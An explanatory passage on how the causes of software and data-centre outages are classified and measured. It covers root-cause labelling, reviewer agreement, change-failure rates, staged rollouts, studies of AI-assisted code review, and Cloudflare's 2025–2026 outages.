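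Almost none of the 112 incidents came from mistakes in configuration files. Liu and colleagues attributed this partly to Microsoft's tools, which catch many types of bug before release. A cause can therefore be rare in incident reviews because the controls against it work well. A manager who read the table as a ranking of dangers might cut back on configuration checks, and these incidents would then become more common.

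A later Microsoft study, *How to Fight Production Incidents* (2022) by Supriyo Ghosh and colleagues, included every kind of cause. Satarin (2023), in slides about the paper, gives its results for 152 severe incidents at Microsoft Teams, the company's chat and video-call service. The researchers gave each incident one root cause. Code bugs were the most common (27.0%), followed by failures of other services that Teams depends on (16.4%), infrastructure (15.8%), deployment errors (13.2%) and configuration bugs (12.5%). Human error was not a category. But when the researchers coded the lessons in the same reviews, 11.8% were for people to change their behaviour and 7.9% were for better documentation or training, about a fifth in total.

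The Teams study includes only the 152 incidents with a complete review, which excluded about 35% of the original pool, or about 82 incidents. Code bugs caused 41 of the 152, or 27%. If they caused none of the excluded incidents, their share of the whole pool was 18%, and if they caused all of them, it was 53%. Nobody can check the true figure, but it is probably much closer to 27% than to either extreme.

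Missing reviews are common elsewhere too. For *Incidents* (2019), an engineer reviewed several hundred incidents at one company and found that over 40% had ended by themselves while people were still investigating. The engineer wrote that such incidents don't get a post-mortem. A collection of post-mortems will therefore contain few of them, and the share it gives for each cause will describe the incidents that somebody managed to explain.

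### Why one root cause per incident is too few

*AutoARTS* (Dogga, Bansal and colleagues) argues that a single root-cause label is inadequate. Starting in 2020, a team of two to four people spent more than four person-years analysing 2,051 high-impact incidents in 468 Azure services. They read each incident report, its post-mortem, the engineers' discussion and the repair tasks that followed, and asked the engineers about anything unclear. They then labelled every contributing factor they could find.

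In one of their cases, a service became unavailable after a single customer sent it 60 times the load it could handle. The engineer who wrote the original review labeled the cause "Service – Load Threshold". The label was accurate, but neither the customer's system nor the service limited the number of requests. The overload also made requests fail, and a bug in the error handling did not release the memory and other resources those requests had used. No automatic monitor detected the early symptoms. When the service went down, the team could not see its own measurements because it stored them in the same place. The researchers thought that limiting requests, fixing the bug, or having a monitor restart the service could have prevented the outage.

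The incidents had an average of 3.6 identified contributing factors, and about three-quarters had more than one. Problems with detection contributed to 61% of incidents, problems in writing code, settings or instructions to 50%, and failures in another service to 37%. The shares of the ten broad categories add up to 237% because one incident can fall into several categories. The same overlap makes it impossible to divide the online shop's failures between error and missing controls.

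The number of factors found depends partly on who looks for them. The team had 346 detailed labels to choose from by the end, and a reviewer who spends a day on an incident will find more factors than one who spends an hour. Many of the factors are missing controls, such as an alert or a test, which are easy to identify in hindsight. An average of 3.6 factors is good evidence that one label is too few, but another team could reasonably have found two or six.

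The study is less helpful on individual error. One of its broad categories, "Process", contributed to 18% of incidents and covers human errors, flawed processes and the lack of a process. An incident gets this label whether an engineer deleted the wrong database or the company never wrote a procedure for deleting databases, so the category combines two explanations that a manager would want to separate. Process incidents also took the longest to repair, at 123 hours on average. One example in the study is the accidental deletion of a database.

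### Recent figures from generative AI services and data centres

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 in the Microsoft services that give customers access to large AI models. Its analysis of causes includes only severe incidents with a detailed root-cause account, excludes false alarms, and assigns each incident one root cause. The paper does not give the number of incidents because Microsoft's policy did not allow it.

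| Root cause | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 27.2% | Worn-out processors, network and storage failures |
| Configuration | 24.5% | Wrong, conflicting or missing settings |
| Code bug | 21.5% | Faults in the service's own programs |
| External usage | 14.1% | Customers using the service incorrectly |
| Operation error | 12.7% | Staff mistakes, such as using expired credentials |

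The total for human error in these percentages depends on which mistakes are counted. Operation errors alone account for 12.7%. More than half of the configuration category consists of misconfigurations, which Chen and colleagues say are typically due to human mistakes. Adding these brings the total to 25.8%, and including customers' mistakes raises it to 39.9%. That total still excludes programmers' mistakes, which are listed in the table as code bugs.

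Code bugs account for a much smaller share here than software did at Google, but this doesn't show that programmers have improved. Google's software category may include faults that Chen and colleagues would classify as configuration problems, and new AI services that depend on scarce processors may have more hardware problems.

Surveys of data-centre operators give much higher figures for human error. In February and March 2026, the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres and advises their operators, asked operators how much human error had contributed to any significant, serious or severe outages they had had over the past three years. *Annual outage analysis 2026*, by Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, reports that 92% of the 220 who answered considered it at least a minor contributor. About three in ten called it a major one, and the rest of the 92% split almost evenly between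 moderate and minor.

The 92% is a share of respondents, but the report treats it as a share of outages, stating that human error contributes to nine out of ten. These shares can differ greatly. If each outage had an independent 50% chance of involving human error and every organisation had had three outages, about 87.5% of organisations (1 − 0.5³) would have had at least one involving human error. Many of the respondents will have had only one or two outages, so the true share of outages may not be far below 92%, but the survey can't establish it. Uptime's estimate from earlier data is between two-thirds and four-fifths of major outages.

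Uptime treats human error as a contributing factor and generally not as a root cause. In its 2025 survey, 96 respondents named the primary cause of their most recent impactful outage. Power was the most common at 45%, and human error was not among the causes listed. Donnellan and colleagues explain that when a slip during maintenance makes a backup power unit fail, operators usually record a power problem. Similarly, a procedural error during cooling system maintenance in 2025 stopped a chiller and disrupted the exchange operator CME's trading systems for 11 hours. Their list of major outages that year gives the cause as "Cooling failure".

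Wording matters as much as categories. ITdaily's *Human Errors Remain Main Cause of Data Center Power Outages* reported from the previous year's Uptime analysis that human error had caused a major outage at 40% of organisations in three years. The gap between this figure and the 92% does not show that human error more than doubled in a year, because it is much easier to agree that an error contributed to an outage than that it caused one. The two percentages may also refer to different groups of organisations.

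Uptime also asked how human error had contributed, and allowed up to three answers. Among 199 respondents, 59% said that data-centre staff had failed to follow procedures and 36% said that the procedures were wrong. The first answer may reflect more than individual error, since a technician may skip a step because it is impossible to carry out or because nobody has explained it. In the 2025 survey, 87% of the 98 respondents who had experienced an impactful outage said that better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it. Most operators therefore believe both that people made mistakes and that the organisation could have prevented the outage.

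### One outage under different coding schemes

An invented outage shows how much the result depends on the choice of labels. An engineer at an online shop wants card payments to time out after 30 seconds. The settings file expects milliseconds, but she enters 30 instead of 30,000. The written procedure requires trying new settings on a test server first, but that server has been broken for weeks, so she skips this step. The shop has no staged rollout, which would send the new file to a few servers first and continue only if nothing broke. Every server receives the file at once, and card payments stop. The shop also has no alert for failed payments, so it learns of the problem 40 minutes later, when a customer phones.

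Suppose 40 of the shop's 100 outages in a year are like this one, and the other 60 are hardware faults that involve neither an error nor a missing control. The table shows what a reader would conclude from each scheme.

| Scheme | Likely label for the payment outage | Share due to human error | Share due to missing controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, triggers | Configuration push | 0% | 0% |
| Google, root causes | Deployment planning | 0% | 40% |
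| *How to Fight Production Incidents* | Configuration bug | 0% | 0% |
| Dogga and colleagues | Authoring, deployment, detection and process | Up to 40% | 40% |
| Chen and colleagues | Configuration (misconfiguration) | 0%, or 40% if misconfigurations count | 0% |
| Donnellan and colleagues, primary cause | IT systems | 0% | 0% |
| Donnellan and colleagues, role of human error | Major contributor | 40% | Not asked |

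The share due to human error ranges from 0% to 40%, although the outages are identical. A survey of organisations could give a higher figure, because the shop would count as a single respondent and would answer that human error had contributed to its outages. If every shop had a year like this one, the survey would report 100%. Liu and colleagues would probably have excluded the payment outage, because the program handled the number it received correctly.

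Reviewers could also disagree about which label fits some incidents. A reviewer using Google's root causes could choose "development process failure" instead of "deployment planning", and one using the Teams scheme could choose "deployment error" instead of "configuration bug". So the results depend on the reviewers as well as on the list of labels.

### Measuring agreement between reviewers

Researchers usually check a coding scheme by having two people label the same incidents independently. The percentage on which they agree is misleading, because two people who labelled at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

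κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two reviewers label each of 100 incidents as individual error or missing control. They agree on 70, and each uses both labels equally often. By chance, both would choose individual error in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases and missing control in another 25%, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, which means that 70% agreement is only two-fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

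Both reviewers would report that individual error caused 50% of incidents, even though they disagree about 30 of the incidents. A company that used these labels to decide which engineers needed training would choose quite different people depending on whose labels it used.

Raw agreement is even less informative when one label is much more common. Suppose two reviewers each attribute 90 of 100 incidents to missing controls and ten to individual error, but choose entirely different incidents for the ten. They agree on 80% of the incidents without agreeing on a single case of individual error.

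| | Both choose individual error | Both choose missing control | They disagree | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels used equally often | 35 | 35 | 30 | 50% | 0.40 |
| Missing control used for 90% | 0 | 80 | 20 | 82% | −0.11 |

In the second case the reviewers agree on 80% of incidents, more than in the first, but they never agree that an incident was caused by individual error. Their kappa is slightly below zero. Anyone who reports that individual error caused a small share of incidents should therefore report kappa as well.

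Chen and colleagues report a very high kappa of 0.930 for root causes. If their two coders used the five categories about as often as the published shares suggest, chance agreement was about 22% and they agreed on roughly 95% of incidents. But they went through several rounds of labelling, met to settle differences, and reported the round with the best agreement, so the figure overstates how well two newcomers would agree. When an incident fitted several categories, they chose the one most prominent in the incident and the engineers' discussion. Two people can apply that rule consistently even if the engineers spent most of their discussion on the wrong problem.

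Labelling in everyday work is much less reliable. Dogga and colleagues checked 1,241 Microsoft reviews and judged that 29% of the engineers' root-cause labels were wrong. One sample of 600,000 reviews involved 34,000 people, who had different levels of expertise and read the labels differently. In a larger sample of about 1.7 million root-cause analyses, around 20% had the label "Other" and around 58% had a label that included the word, such as "Network - Other". A company can calculate precise shares from such records but learn little from them about why its systems fail.

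### Common gaps, recurrence and exposure

Findings that hold up under quite different classification schemes deserve the most trust. One is that changes often trigger incidents. They triggered about two-thirds of Google's outages, and *Incidents* found them to be the leading trigger at another company, with about a third of the harm to customers. In the Azure collection, a bug from a code change contributed to 25% of incidents. Another is that detection is often weak. A missing alert contributed to 34% of the Azure incidents, and 17% of the Teams incidents lacked a monitor or the measurements a monitor would need. In Microsoft's generative AI services, people noticed 38.3% of incidents before any automatic monitor did, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services. An operator with no better information could sensibly start by examining its own releases and alerts.

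Labelling several factors per incident also shows which ones occur together. In 15% of the Azure incidents, a bug from a code change combined with a missing alert. That is about 60% of the incidents with such a bug, whereas about 25% of the other incidents had a missing alert. This may mean that an alert would have stopped many of the bugs from doing serious harm, since a bug that an alert catches within minutes is unlikely to become a high-impact incident and enter the collection. But reviewers may also look harder for a missing alert once they have found a bug.

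Microsoft has acted on such totals. Dogga and colleagues report that one large organisation within Azure began to require a minimum level of testing after the labels showed that untested code was contributing to many incidents. Microsoft also formed an engineering group to build a shared tool for all services because limits on requests were often missing.

The published shares cannot show whether failures recur. About 513 of the Azure incidents, or 25%, involved a bug from a code change. That share would be the same whether nearly all 468 services had about one such incident each or 51 services had about ten each. The first pattern would suggest an ordinary hazard of writing software, and the second would suggest that 51 teams had failed to learn from their earlier incidents. To distinguish the two, reviewers have to link each incident to earlier ones in the same service and record which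 feature they share. A common label is not enough, because two incidents with a missing alert may have needed different alerts.

The shares also cannot show how well a control works, because they leave out exposure. For example, to tell whether services without an alert have more incidents, a reader would need to know how many services lack one, including those that had no incident.

| Services that lack the alert (invented) | Incidents in services that lack it | Incident rate without the alert, compared with the rate with it |
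|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 4.6 times as high |
| 34% | 34% | The same |
| 60% | 34% | About a third as high |

The alert looks very valuable in the first row, but in the last row services without it do better, perhaps because teams install alerts mainly on complicated services that fail often. The collection of incidents would look the same in all three cases. One Microsoft engineer came closer to a proper comparison, telling Dogga and colleagues that services with mature certificate management had fewer outages. But careful teams may both manage their certificates well and avoid outages for other reasons.

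The same problem affects the finding that changes trigger most outages. Before the main analysis in *Incidents*, the engineer checked only whether a change had come before each of just over 100 critical incidents, and found that one had in more than two-thirds of them. But the company made a few thousand changes every working day, or several a minute during office hours, so some change came shortly before almost any incident. Since the company knew how many changes it made, it could at least calculate its change failure rate. An operator can compare that rate between engineers, and between changes with and without a particular safeguard.

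## Using change-failure data to compare people with safeguards

A company can calculate its change failure rate in the same way as an individual engineer's:

change failure rate = changes that caused a failure needing repair / all changes to the live system

The change-failure rate divides failed changes by all changes, including the successful ones that incident reviews leave out. In *Understanding Software Failures Through Incident Report Analysis*, Aldea (2025) used a language model to label 348 public incident reports and found that over half of the incidents came from software changes. Google similarly found that releases of new programs and settings triggered 68% of its outages. Neither figure measures how risky a change is. Suppose changes caused 50 incidents at a company in a year. If the company released 500 changes, one in ten went wrong, and its release process needs urgent repair.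 If it released 50,000, one in 1,000 went wrong, and it may have little to gain from checking changes more closely.

Failures also increase when people release more changes. A company that makes 1,000 changes a month with a failure rate of 2% has 20 failures a month. If it makes 2,000 changes at the same rate, it has 40. The engineers on call then have twice as many failures to deal with, even though people are as careful as before and the safeguards work as well. To get back to 20 failures, the company would have to halve its failure rate to 1%. This is a practical problem now that AI tools write so much code. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify has altered its testing, its monitoring and its capacity to undo changes to cope with the higher volume.

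### Two authors and two release routes

Suppose a company releases some changes through a staged rollout and the rest to every server at once. Staged changes fail 2% of the time and unstaged ones 12%, whoever wrote them. Author A made 100 changes and staged 20 of them, and 10 of the 100 failed. Author B also made 100 changes but staged 80, and 4 failed. The difference in staging fully explains why A's failure rate is two and a half times B's, so the gap isn't evidence that A was more careless.

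| Route | Failure rate | A's changes | A's failures | B's changes | B's failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstaged | 12% | 80 | 9.6 | 20 | 2.4 |
| Staged | 2% | 20 | 0.4 | 80 | 1.6 |
| Both | – | 100 | 10 | 100 | 4 |

The fractions are long-run averages. A and B have the same failure rate on each route, so the whole difference between them comes from the route. If the company gave A's job to B but released the changes the same way, it should still expect 10 failures, compared with 2 if it staged all of A's changes.

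It still matters who chose the route. If A's service has no staged rollout, the safeguard is missing and retraining A would achieve nothing. If A could have used a staged rollout but skipped it to save time, A bypassed a safeguard, and the reviewer should check how often others on the team do the same. When most of them do, the company would gain more from making staging compulsory than from warning A.

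The numbers are also small. If two authors were equally likely to cause each of 14 failures, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 about one time in six. A company with 200 engineers will find many such pairs. If A has more failures than B on both routes in longer records, that would be better evidence of a difference between them, although A might still be doing more difficult work.

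### Risky changes on stricter routes

Change-failure data can make a good safeguard look useless. Engineers often use staged rollouts for the changes that worry them, so staged changes may fail more often than unstaged ones even when staging works well.

Suppose a company makes 200 risky changes and 800 routine ones in a year. Without staging, 20% of the risky changes and 2% of the routine ones would fail. Staging would prevent three-quarters of the failures in each group. The company stages most of the risky changes and few of the routine ones.

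| Type of change | Staged | Failures | Rate | Unstaged | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 180 | 9 | 5% | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Routine | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5% | 700 | 14 | 2% |
| All | 280 | 9.5 | 3.4% | 720 | 18 | 2.5% |

Overall, staged changes fail more often than unstaged ones. A manager who saw only the bottom row might end staging to speed up releases, which would roughly double failures, from 27.5 to 56 a year. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

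*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) examined code changes by AI agents and by people, in projects that accept some changes without review. Among the agents' changes, 69% of those to tests went unreviewed, compared with 41% of refactoring (reorganising code without altering what it does) and 25% of bug fixes. For changes written by people, the unreviewed share ranged only from 8% to 14% across types. The study suggests that projects decide which of the agents' changes to review by how risky they seem. A faulty test rarely breaks a live system, so a simple comparison of reviewed and unreviewed changes would make review look less useful than it is.

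Contributors who know the code least can also receive the least review. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, 79% of accepted AI-assisted changes had received no review or comment from anyone but the contributor. Changes from developers with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. If these changes failed more often, either inexperience or the lack of review could explain it. Comparing failure rates only by contributor would exaggerate the effect of inexperience, and comparing them only by whether changes were reviewed would exaggerate the benefit of review.

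A company can reduce both kinds of bias by comparing changes of similar risk. It can start by estimating risk with the measures researchers use to predict faulty changes, such as the number of lines and files a change touches. But an engineer may stage a change because she knows something about it that no measure records. Choosing at random which routine changes to stage is a stronger method. With the rates in the table, a trial would need about 850 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is about two years' worth of this company's routine changes, so random trials suit large operators better than small ones.

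Where a trial is impractical, a company can make staging compulsory for one group of teams before another. If the failure rate then falls only in the first group, differences between the groups' mixes of risky and routine work can't easily explain the fall, provided those mixes stay the same.

### What counts as a failed change

DORA, a Google Cloud research programme on software delivery, defines the change fail rate as the percentage of deployments that cause failures in production. A deployment puts a new version or setting into use, and production is the live system that customers rely on. Because the rate counts all failures equally, it hides much of the benefit of staging.

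Suppose a faulty release breaks all of a company's 1,000 servers for half an hour. With a staged rollout, the same release might break ten servers for half an hour before somebody withdraws it. Each case counts as one failed change, although staging has cut the harm by 99%. The 2% failure rate in the two-author example is therefore realistic only if the company ignores failures that never spread beyond the first few servers. A company that counts them may find that staging barely affects its change failure rate, so it should also measure the harm per failure.

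If an automatic test rejects a faulty change before release, nobody deploys it, so it counts as neither a deployment nor a failure. The corrected version counts as one successful deployment. To find out how many errors the test catches, the company has to count rejected changes separately, just as the online shop had to count near misses.

Someone also has to connect each failure to the change that caused it. Aldea reports that Kapel and colleagues found this difficult at ING, a Dutch bank, because incident reports were often vague and lacked formal links to changes. Wu and colleagues found that internal policies at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, influenced how people documented incidents. If a company can trace only three-quarters of its change-caused failures, it will record a true rate of 4% as 3%. A staged rollout also makes a faulty change easier to identify, because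 only the servers with the new version break. The company may therefore trace nearly all the failures caused by staged changes but miss some of those caused by unstaged ones.

Some failures appear long after the change. Bunschoten (2025), in *Linking Software Changes to Incident Reports*, classified 258 of Google's public incident reports, mostly automatically. Of the 53 incidents attributed to code defects, 43 appeared soon after the fault was introduced, and the others appeared later or had unclear timing. Last month's changes will therefore look safer than last year's until their slower failures appear. A fair comparison counts failures over the same length of time after every change, such as 30 days.

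DORA now pairs the change fail rate with a deployment rework rate, the percentage of deployments that are unplanned work to fix bugs. If one release in 100 breaks the live system and the team needs three further releases to repair it, the company has a change fail rate of about 1% and a rework rate of about 3%. According to the analyst firm RedMonk (2025), DORA introduced the rework rate in 2024 because the change fail rate behaved differently from its other measures of delivery performance. The rework rate is useful when teams disagree about what counts as a failure, since an unplanned repair is easier to recognise. But it also rises when a team becomes quicker to fix small bugs, so an increase does not necessarily indicate carelessness.

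### DORA's surveys

DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on interviews, other qualitative data and a survey of nearly 5,000 people (Google Cloud, 2025) conducted between 13 June and 21 July 2025. Its main conclusion is that AI amplifies the strengths of organisations that already perform well and the problems of those that struggle. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, wrote that AI improved throughput, "but often at the cost of stability". Throughput here means how quickly and how often teams deliver changes, and stability means how rarely those changes fail or need rework.

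This suggests that AI tools expose weaknesses in an organisation's safeguards, but the survey can't establish it. Teams that use a lot of AI may differ from other teams in many ways, such as the age of their software and the pressure to release quickly. The effects are also hard to convert into failure rates. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the 2025 analysis measured changes in standard deviations from the mean, that is, relative to how much results usually vary. A manager can't tell from such a figure whether the failure rate rose from 5% to 6% or from 5% to 10%.

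The survey's other weakness is that it relies on people's answers. DORA's *Survey Questions* shows that the survey asked about AI use on the main application or service each respondent worked on. A developer may not know how many deployments a service had last month, let alone how many failed. *Quick Check updates* (Harvey, 2026) advises teams that assess themselves to gather everyone responsible for an application and see whether they agree on the answers. This is sensible, but it would be unnecessary if everyone read the same figure from a log. Even accurate answers would describe whole teams and services, so they could not show whether one author's changes fail more often than another's on the same release route.

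Material from 2026 does not change this picture much. DORA added the rework rate to its self-assessment in April, but the benchmarks still came from its 2025 research. In a report on the financial return from AI-assisted development, DORA also warned that productivity often falls at first, according to the Japanese news article *「生成AIは失敗だった？」 コーディング／開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (@IT, 2026). Developers need time to learn the tools and check a much larger amount of generated code, and testing and approval become bottlenecks. These bottlenecks could weaken safeguards if reviewers start approving changes without reading them, but measuring that requires records of individual changes.

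### AI-assisted code as a test

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records of this kind from a medium-sized software company. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged, or accepted, pull requests per engineer within a year. Output per active developer reached 2.09 times its early-2025 level, and by the end AI had written about 90% of the pull requests, according to the company's labels.

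The number of code reviewers grew by only half while the number of pull requests tripled, and the company came to rely heavily on automatic review.

| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share with an automatic AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

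The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Within a week of submitting an AI-written change, a developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely than after other changes to submit a bug fix to the same part of the codebase, but also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. Developers who submitted AI-written changes were busier in general, and the increase in bug fixes was not significantly greater than the increase in new features.

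These results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence that human review was unnecessary. Like the online shop's count of failures, a flat failure rate can hide changes in both errors and controls. The AI tools may have made fewer errors while review got worse, automatic review may have successfully replaced human review, or people may have mostly been reviewing changes that would not have failed anyway.

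A revert rate is also a poor substitute for a change failure rate. Teams often repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one, and He and colleagues had no record of incidents. They acknowledge that their measures also miss undetected defects and code that will be hard to maintain. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew by an estimated 2.6 times with AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults that nobody previously had time for or new faults in AI-written code.

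Pull requests labelled as AI-written were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts after the mandate. A smaller share of them undid earlier work, but this figure doesn't measure how often somebody later undid them. To compare the failure rates of AI-written and other changes, the company would have to link each revert to the change it reversed and record who or what wrote that change.

Figures from Faros' *Frequently Asked Questions* are much less reassuring. Faros' 2026 report, which used two years of data from 22,000 developers, found that the ratio of production incidents to pull requests had risen by 242.7%, to about 3.4 times its earlier level. Greater output can't explain this, because the ratio divides by the number of pull requests. However, the ratio may include incidents that no code change caused, and it would also rise if companies became better at recording incidents.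 Faros also has a commercial interest in the problem, because it sells a platform that tracks engineering work. Its figures and those of He and colleagues could both be correct, since reverts can stay level while incidents increase. But an increase this large needs confirmation from somebody who can examine individual incidents.

Whether AI-written code gets less review depends on how researchers count. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. Pull requests with traceable AI use were typically less likely to receive a human review, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, probably because a few prolific contributors submitted many AI-assisted changes without review. If those changes failed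 more often, the AI model, the contributors and the missing review would all be possible causes. To separate them, a company would have to compare changes by the same people on the same route.

Press reports linked outages in Amazon's retail business in early 2026 to AI-assisted changes, and the company later introduced stricter approval rules. Outages like these can show that harmful changes got past a company's safeguards, but determining whether AI-assisted changes fail more often than others requires a count of both kinds, including those that caused no trouble. By contrast, He et al. could count changes but not outages.

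Whether stricter approval helps depends on what the approvers do. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the typical reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled, while reviews with a comment stayed at about three a month. Reviewers may still read a change carefully before approving it without comment. But if they are already short of time, requiring another approval may not catch many more errors. A company could test this by recording how many faulty changes the extra approver rejects, and how often changes with the extra approval fail compared with similar changes that needed only one.

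## Judging from repeated outages whether a control was missing

Failure rates are informative only when there are many failures. A company that has had two or three very large outages can't calculate much from them, but it has usually written a detailed review of each one. When two reviews concern the same system, a reader can check whether a safeguard that the first outage showed was missing would have stopped the second, and what the company did about it between the two. Cloudflare published detailed reviews of two outages 17 days apart in late 2025, followed by a repair plan and a report on the plan's completion.

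The company runs a worldwide network of servers that handles traffic between websites and their visitors, blocking attacks and speeding up delivery. When the network fails, many unrelated websites stop working.

### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's Bot Management product scores how likely each website request is to come from a program instead of a person. The scoring model needs a file listing the features, or traits, it should consider. A database query generated a new file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent it to every server at once to keep up with attackers' changing tactics.

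In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, the company's chief executive, Prince (2025), traced the failure to a change in database permissions. At 11:05 UTC, engineers gave database users explicit access to some underlying tables. The query that built Bot Management's feature file listed columns without specifying a database, so it now returned duplicates from those tables. Bot Management normally used about 60 features, but the new file contained more than 200, and the servers had allocated memory for only 200. The oversized file crashed Cloudflare's newer proxy, the program that handles each request, and visitors saw error pages. The older proxy kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked real visitors.

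The first errors reached customers at 11:28, and an automatic test detected them three minutes later. Engineers did not stop the faulty files until 14:24, and most traffic recovered at 14:30. They lost time because they were introducing the permissions change gradually, so the query sometimes ran on an updated part of the database and sometimes on an old part. Good and bad files alternated, and the network kept recovering and failing. This pattern looked like an attack, and by coincidence Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's servers, went down too.

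Cloudflare had a staged rollout, but it covered only the database. The file that the database produced still went to every server. A reviewer who asked only whether engineers had staged the change would have learned that they had, but not that the staging left out the file.

Several other controls could have limited the damage. The servers could have rejected the oversized file and kept the previous one, or the proxy could have let traffic through without a score when Bot Management failed. Prince listed four repairs:

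- checking Cloudflare's own configuration files as strictly as data from customers
- adding more global kill switches, which turn off a feature everywhere at once
- preventing error reports from using up the servers' resources
- reviewing how each part of the proxy fails

His list did not include releasing configuration changes in stages.

### The outage of 5 December 2025

Cloudflare (2025) described the second outage on the day it happened. Researchers had just disclosed a serious vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. To protect customers, engineers increased the amount of each request that Cloudflare's firewall could inspect from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte. They released this change gradually and noticed during the rollout that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Customers did not depend on the tool, so the engineers turned it off through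 the global configuration system, which updates every server within seconds.

The operators used a kill switch and followed its written procedure, but nobody had ever used it on this type of rule, which runs a further set of rules. The older proxy skipped the further rules, as intended, and then tried to read their results. There were none, so the program failed. This bug had been in the code for many years.

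From 08:47 UTC, visitors saw errors on almost every request to websites that used both the older proxy and Cloudflare's managed firewall rules. These sites accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handled. Automatic alerts led engineers to declare an incident at 08:50. They reversed the change at 09:11, and the outage ended a minute later.

The engineers who turned off the tool are hard to blame for this outage. They had a sensible reason, they followed the procedure, and the kill switch had worked before. Most colleagues would probably have done the same in their place, which is what the substitution test checks. A programmer had made an error years earlier, but replacing that person in 2025 would not have removed the bug.

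### What the two outages had in common

The answer depends on which of the three levels of recurrence a reviewer compares.

| Level | 18 November | 5 December | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A change in database permissions | Turning off an internal testing tool | No |
| Mechanism | An oversized file crashed the newer proxy | A missing result caused errors in the older proxy | Only in general terms |
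| Missing control | No staged rollout for the feature file | No staged rollout for the kill switch | Yes |

Cloudflare called the two changes unrelated, and the triggers were different. But the mechanisms were similar, since both programs assumed their input would be valid and had no safe way to continue when it wasn't. At the level of the code, however, the two outages suggest conflicting remedies. After the December outage, Cloudflare pointed out that its newer proxy, written in a stricter programming language, did not have the bug. But the newer proxy had crashed in November, while the older one kept serving pages. Moving every customer to the newer proxy would have prevented the December outage and made the November one worse.

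A staged rollout would probably have limited both outages. Cloudflare's repair plan, *Code Orange* (2025), identifies the ability to change configuration worldwide within seconds as the outages' main common feature. This feature is specific enough to be informative, because a later outage could easily lack it. Cloudflare already released new software in stages, first to its own employees, then to free customers and then to everyone else, and automatically reversed a release if monitoring detected a problem.

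Staging might have limited the damage, since automatic systems noticed both failures within about three minutes. If the December change had gone first to servers handling a representative 1% of traffic, and engineers had taken just as long to reverse it, it would have affected about 0.28% of traffic instead of 28%. But the failure required a particular combination of proxy and firewall rules. If few employees or free customers had that combination, the first stages might not have revealed the problem.

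Staging also slows distribution. The feature file changed every five minutes, which left little time to test each version on a few servers, and Prince considered it critical to distribute the file rapidly. A month later, Cloudflare wrote that near-instant deployment was useful in many cases but "rarely necessary". It had changed its view of the drawbacks of staging, or at least of how much speed mattered.

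The December outage is more revealing than the November one because of what Cloudflare said about its unfinished work. Cloudflare wrote that, after the November outage, it had told hundreds of customers about plans to prevent a single update from causing widespread harm. It believed these changes would have helped on 5 December but had not finished deploying them. The global configuration system was still under review when the engineers used it.

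Seventeen days was not long enough to rebuild the system, which took until spring 2026, but Cloudflare could have restricted its use much sooner. After the December outage, the company stopped all changes to its network until it had better ways to limit and reverse them. If it had imposed a similar freeze in November, engineers would have needed an exception to turn off the testing tool, and somebody might have asked whether the change was urgent. A freeze would also have slowed the response to the React vulnerability, so the company would have had to weigh the risk of another outage against the risk of that delay.

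### Later outages and the repair programme

Cloudflare had another large outage on 20 February 2026, while the repairs were under way. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that it affected customers who bring their own blocks of internet addresses to Cloudflare. Staff had been removing these blocks by hand when customers asked, and the repair programme was replacing risky manual steps with automatic ones. The new software was supposed to request a list of the blocks awaiting deletion, but it left the value of the setting that selected them blank. The server therefore returned every block, and the software began deleting them all.

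An engineer stopped the program after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 of the 4,306 blocks. The rest survived only because the program worked gradually. Engineers restored the last of the withdrawn blocks five hours and seven minutes after the first withdrawals. The trigger and mechanism were new, but a control missing in earlier outages was still missing. Cloudflare was still building staged tests and better correctness checks for its address system, and it had not finished a way to restore an earlier state quickly. The company also planned a limit that would halt any unusually fast or broad withdrawal of addresses.

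On 1 May 2026, Cloudflare announced that the programme was complete. A new system called Snapstone packages configuration changes and releases them gradually, with monitoring and automatic reversal. Where possible, services now keep the last working configuration if they can't read a new one. Cloudflare also wrote mandatory coding rules, and AI tools check engineers' submitted changes against them. One rule bans the programming shortcut that crashed the newer proxy in November.

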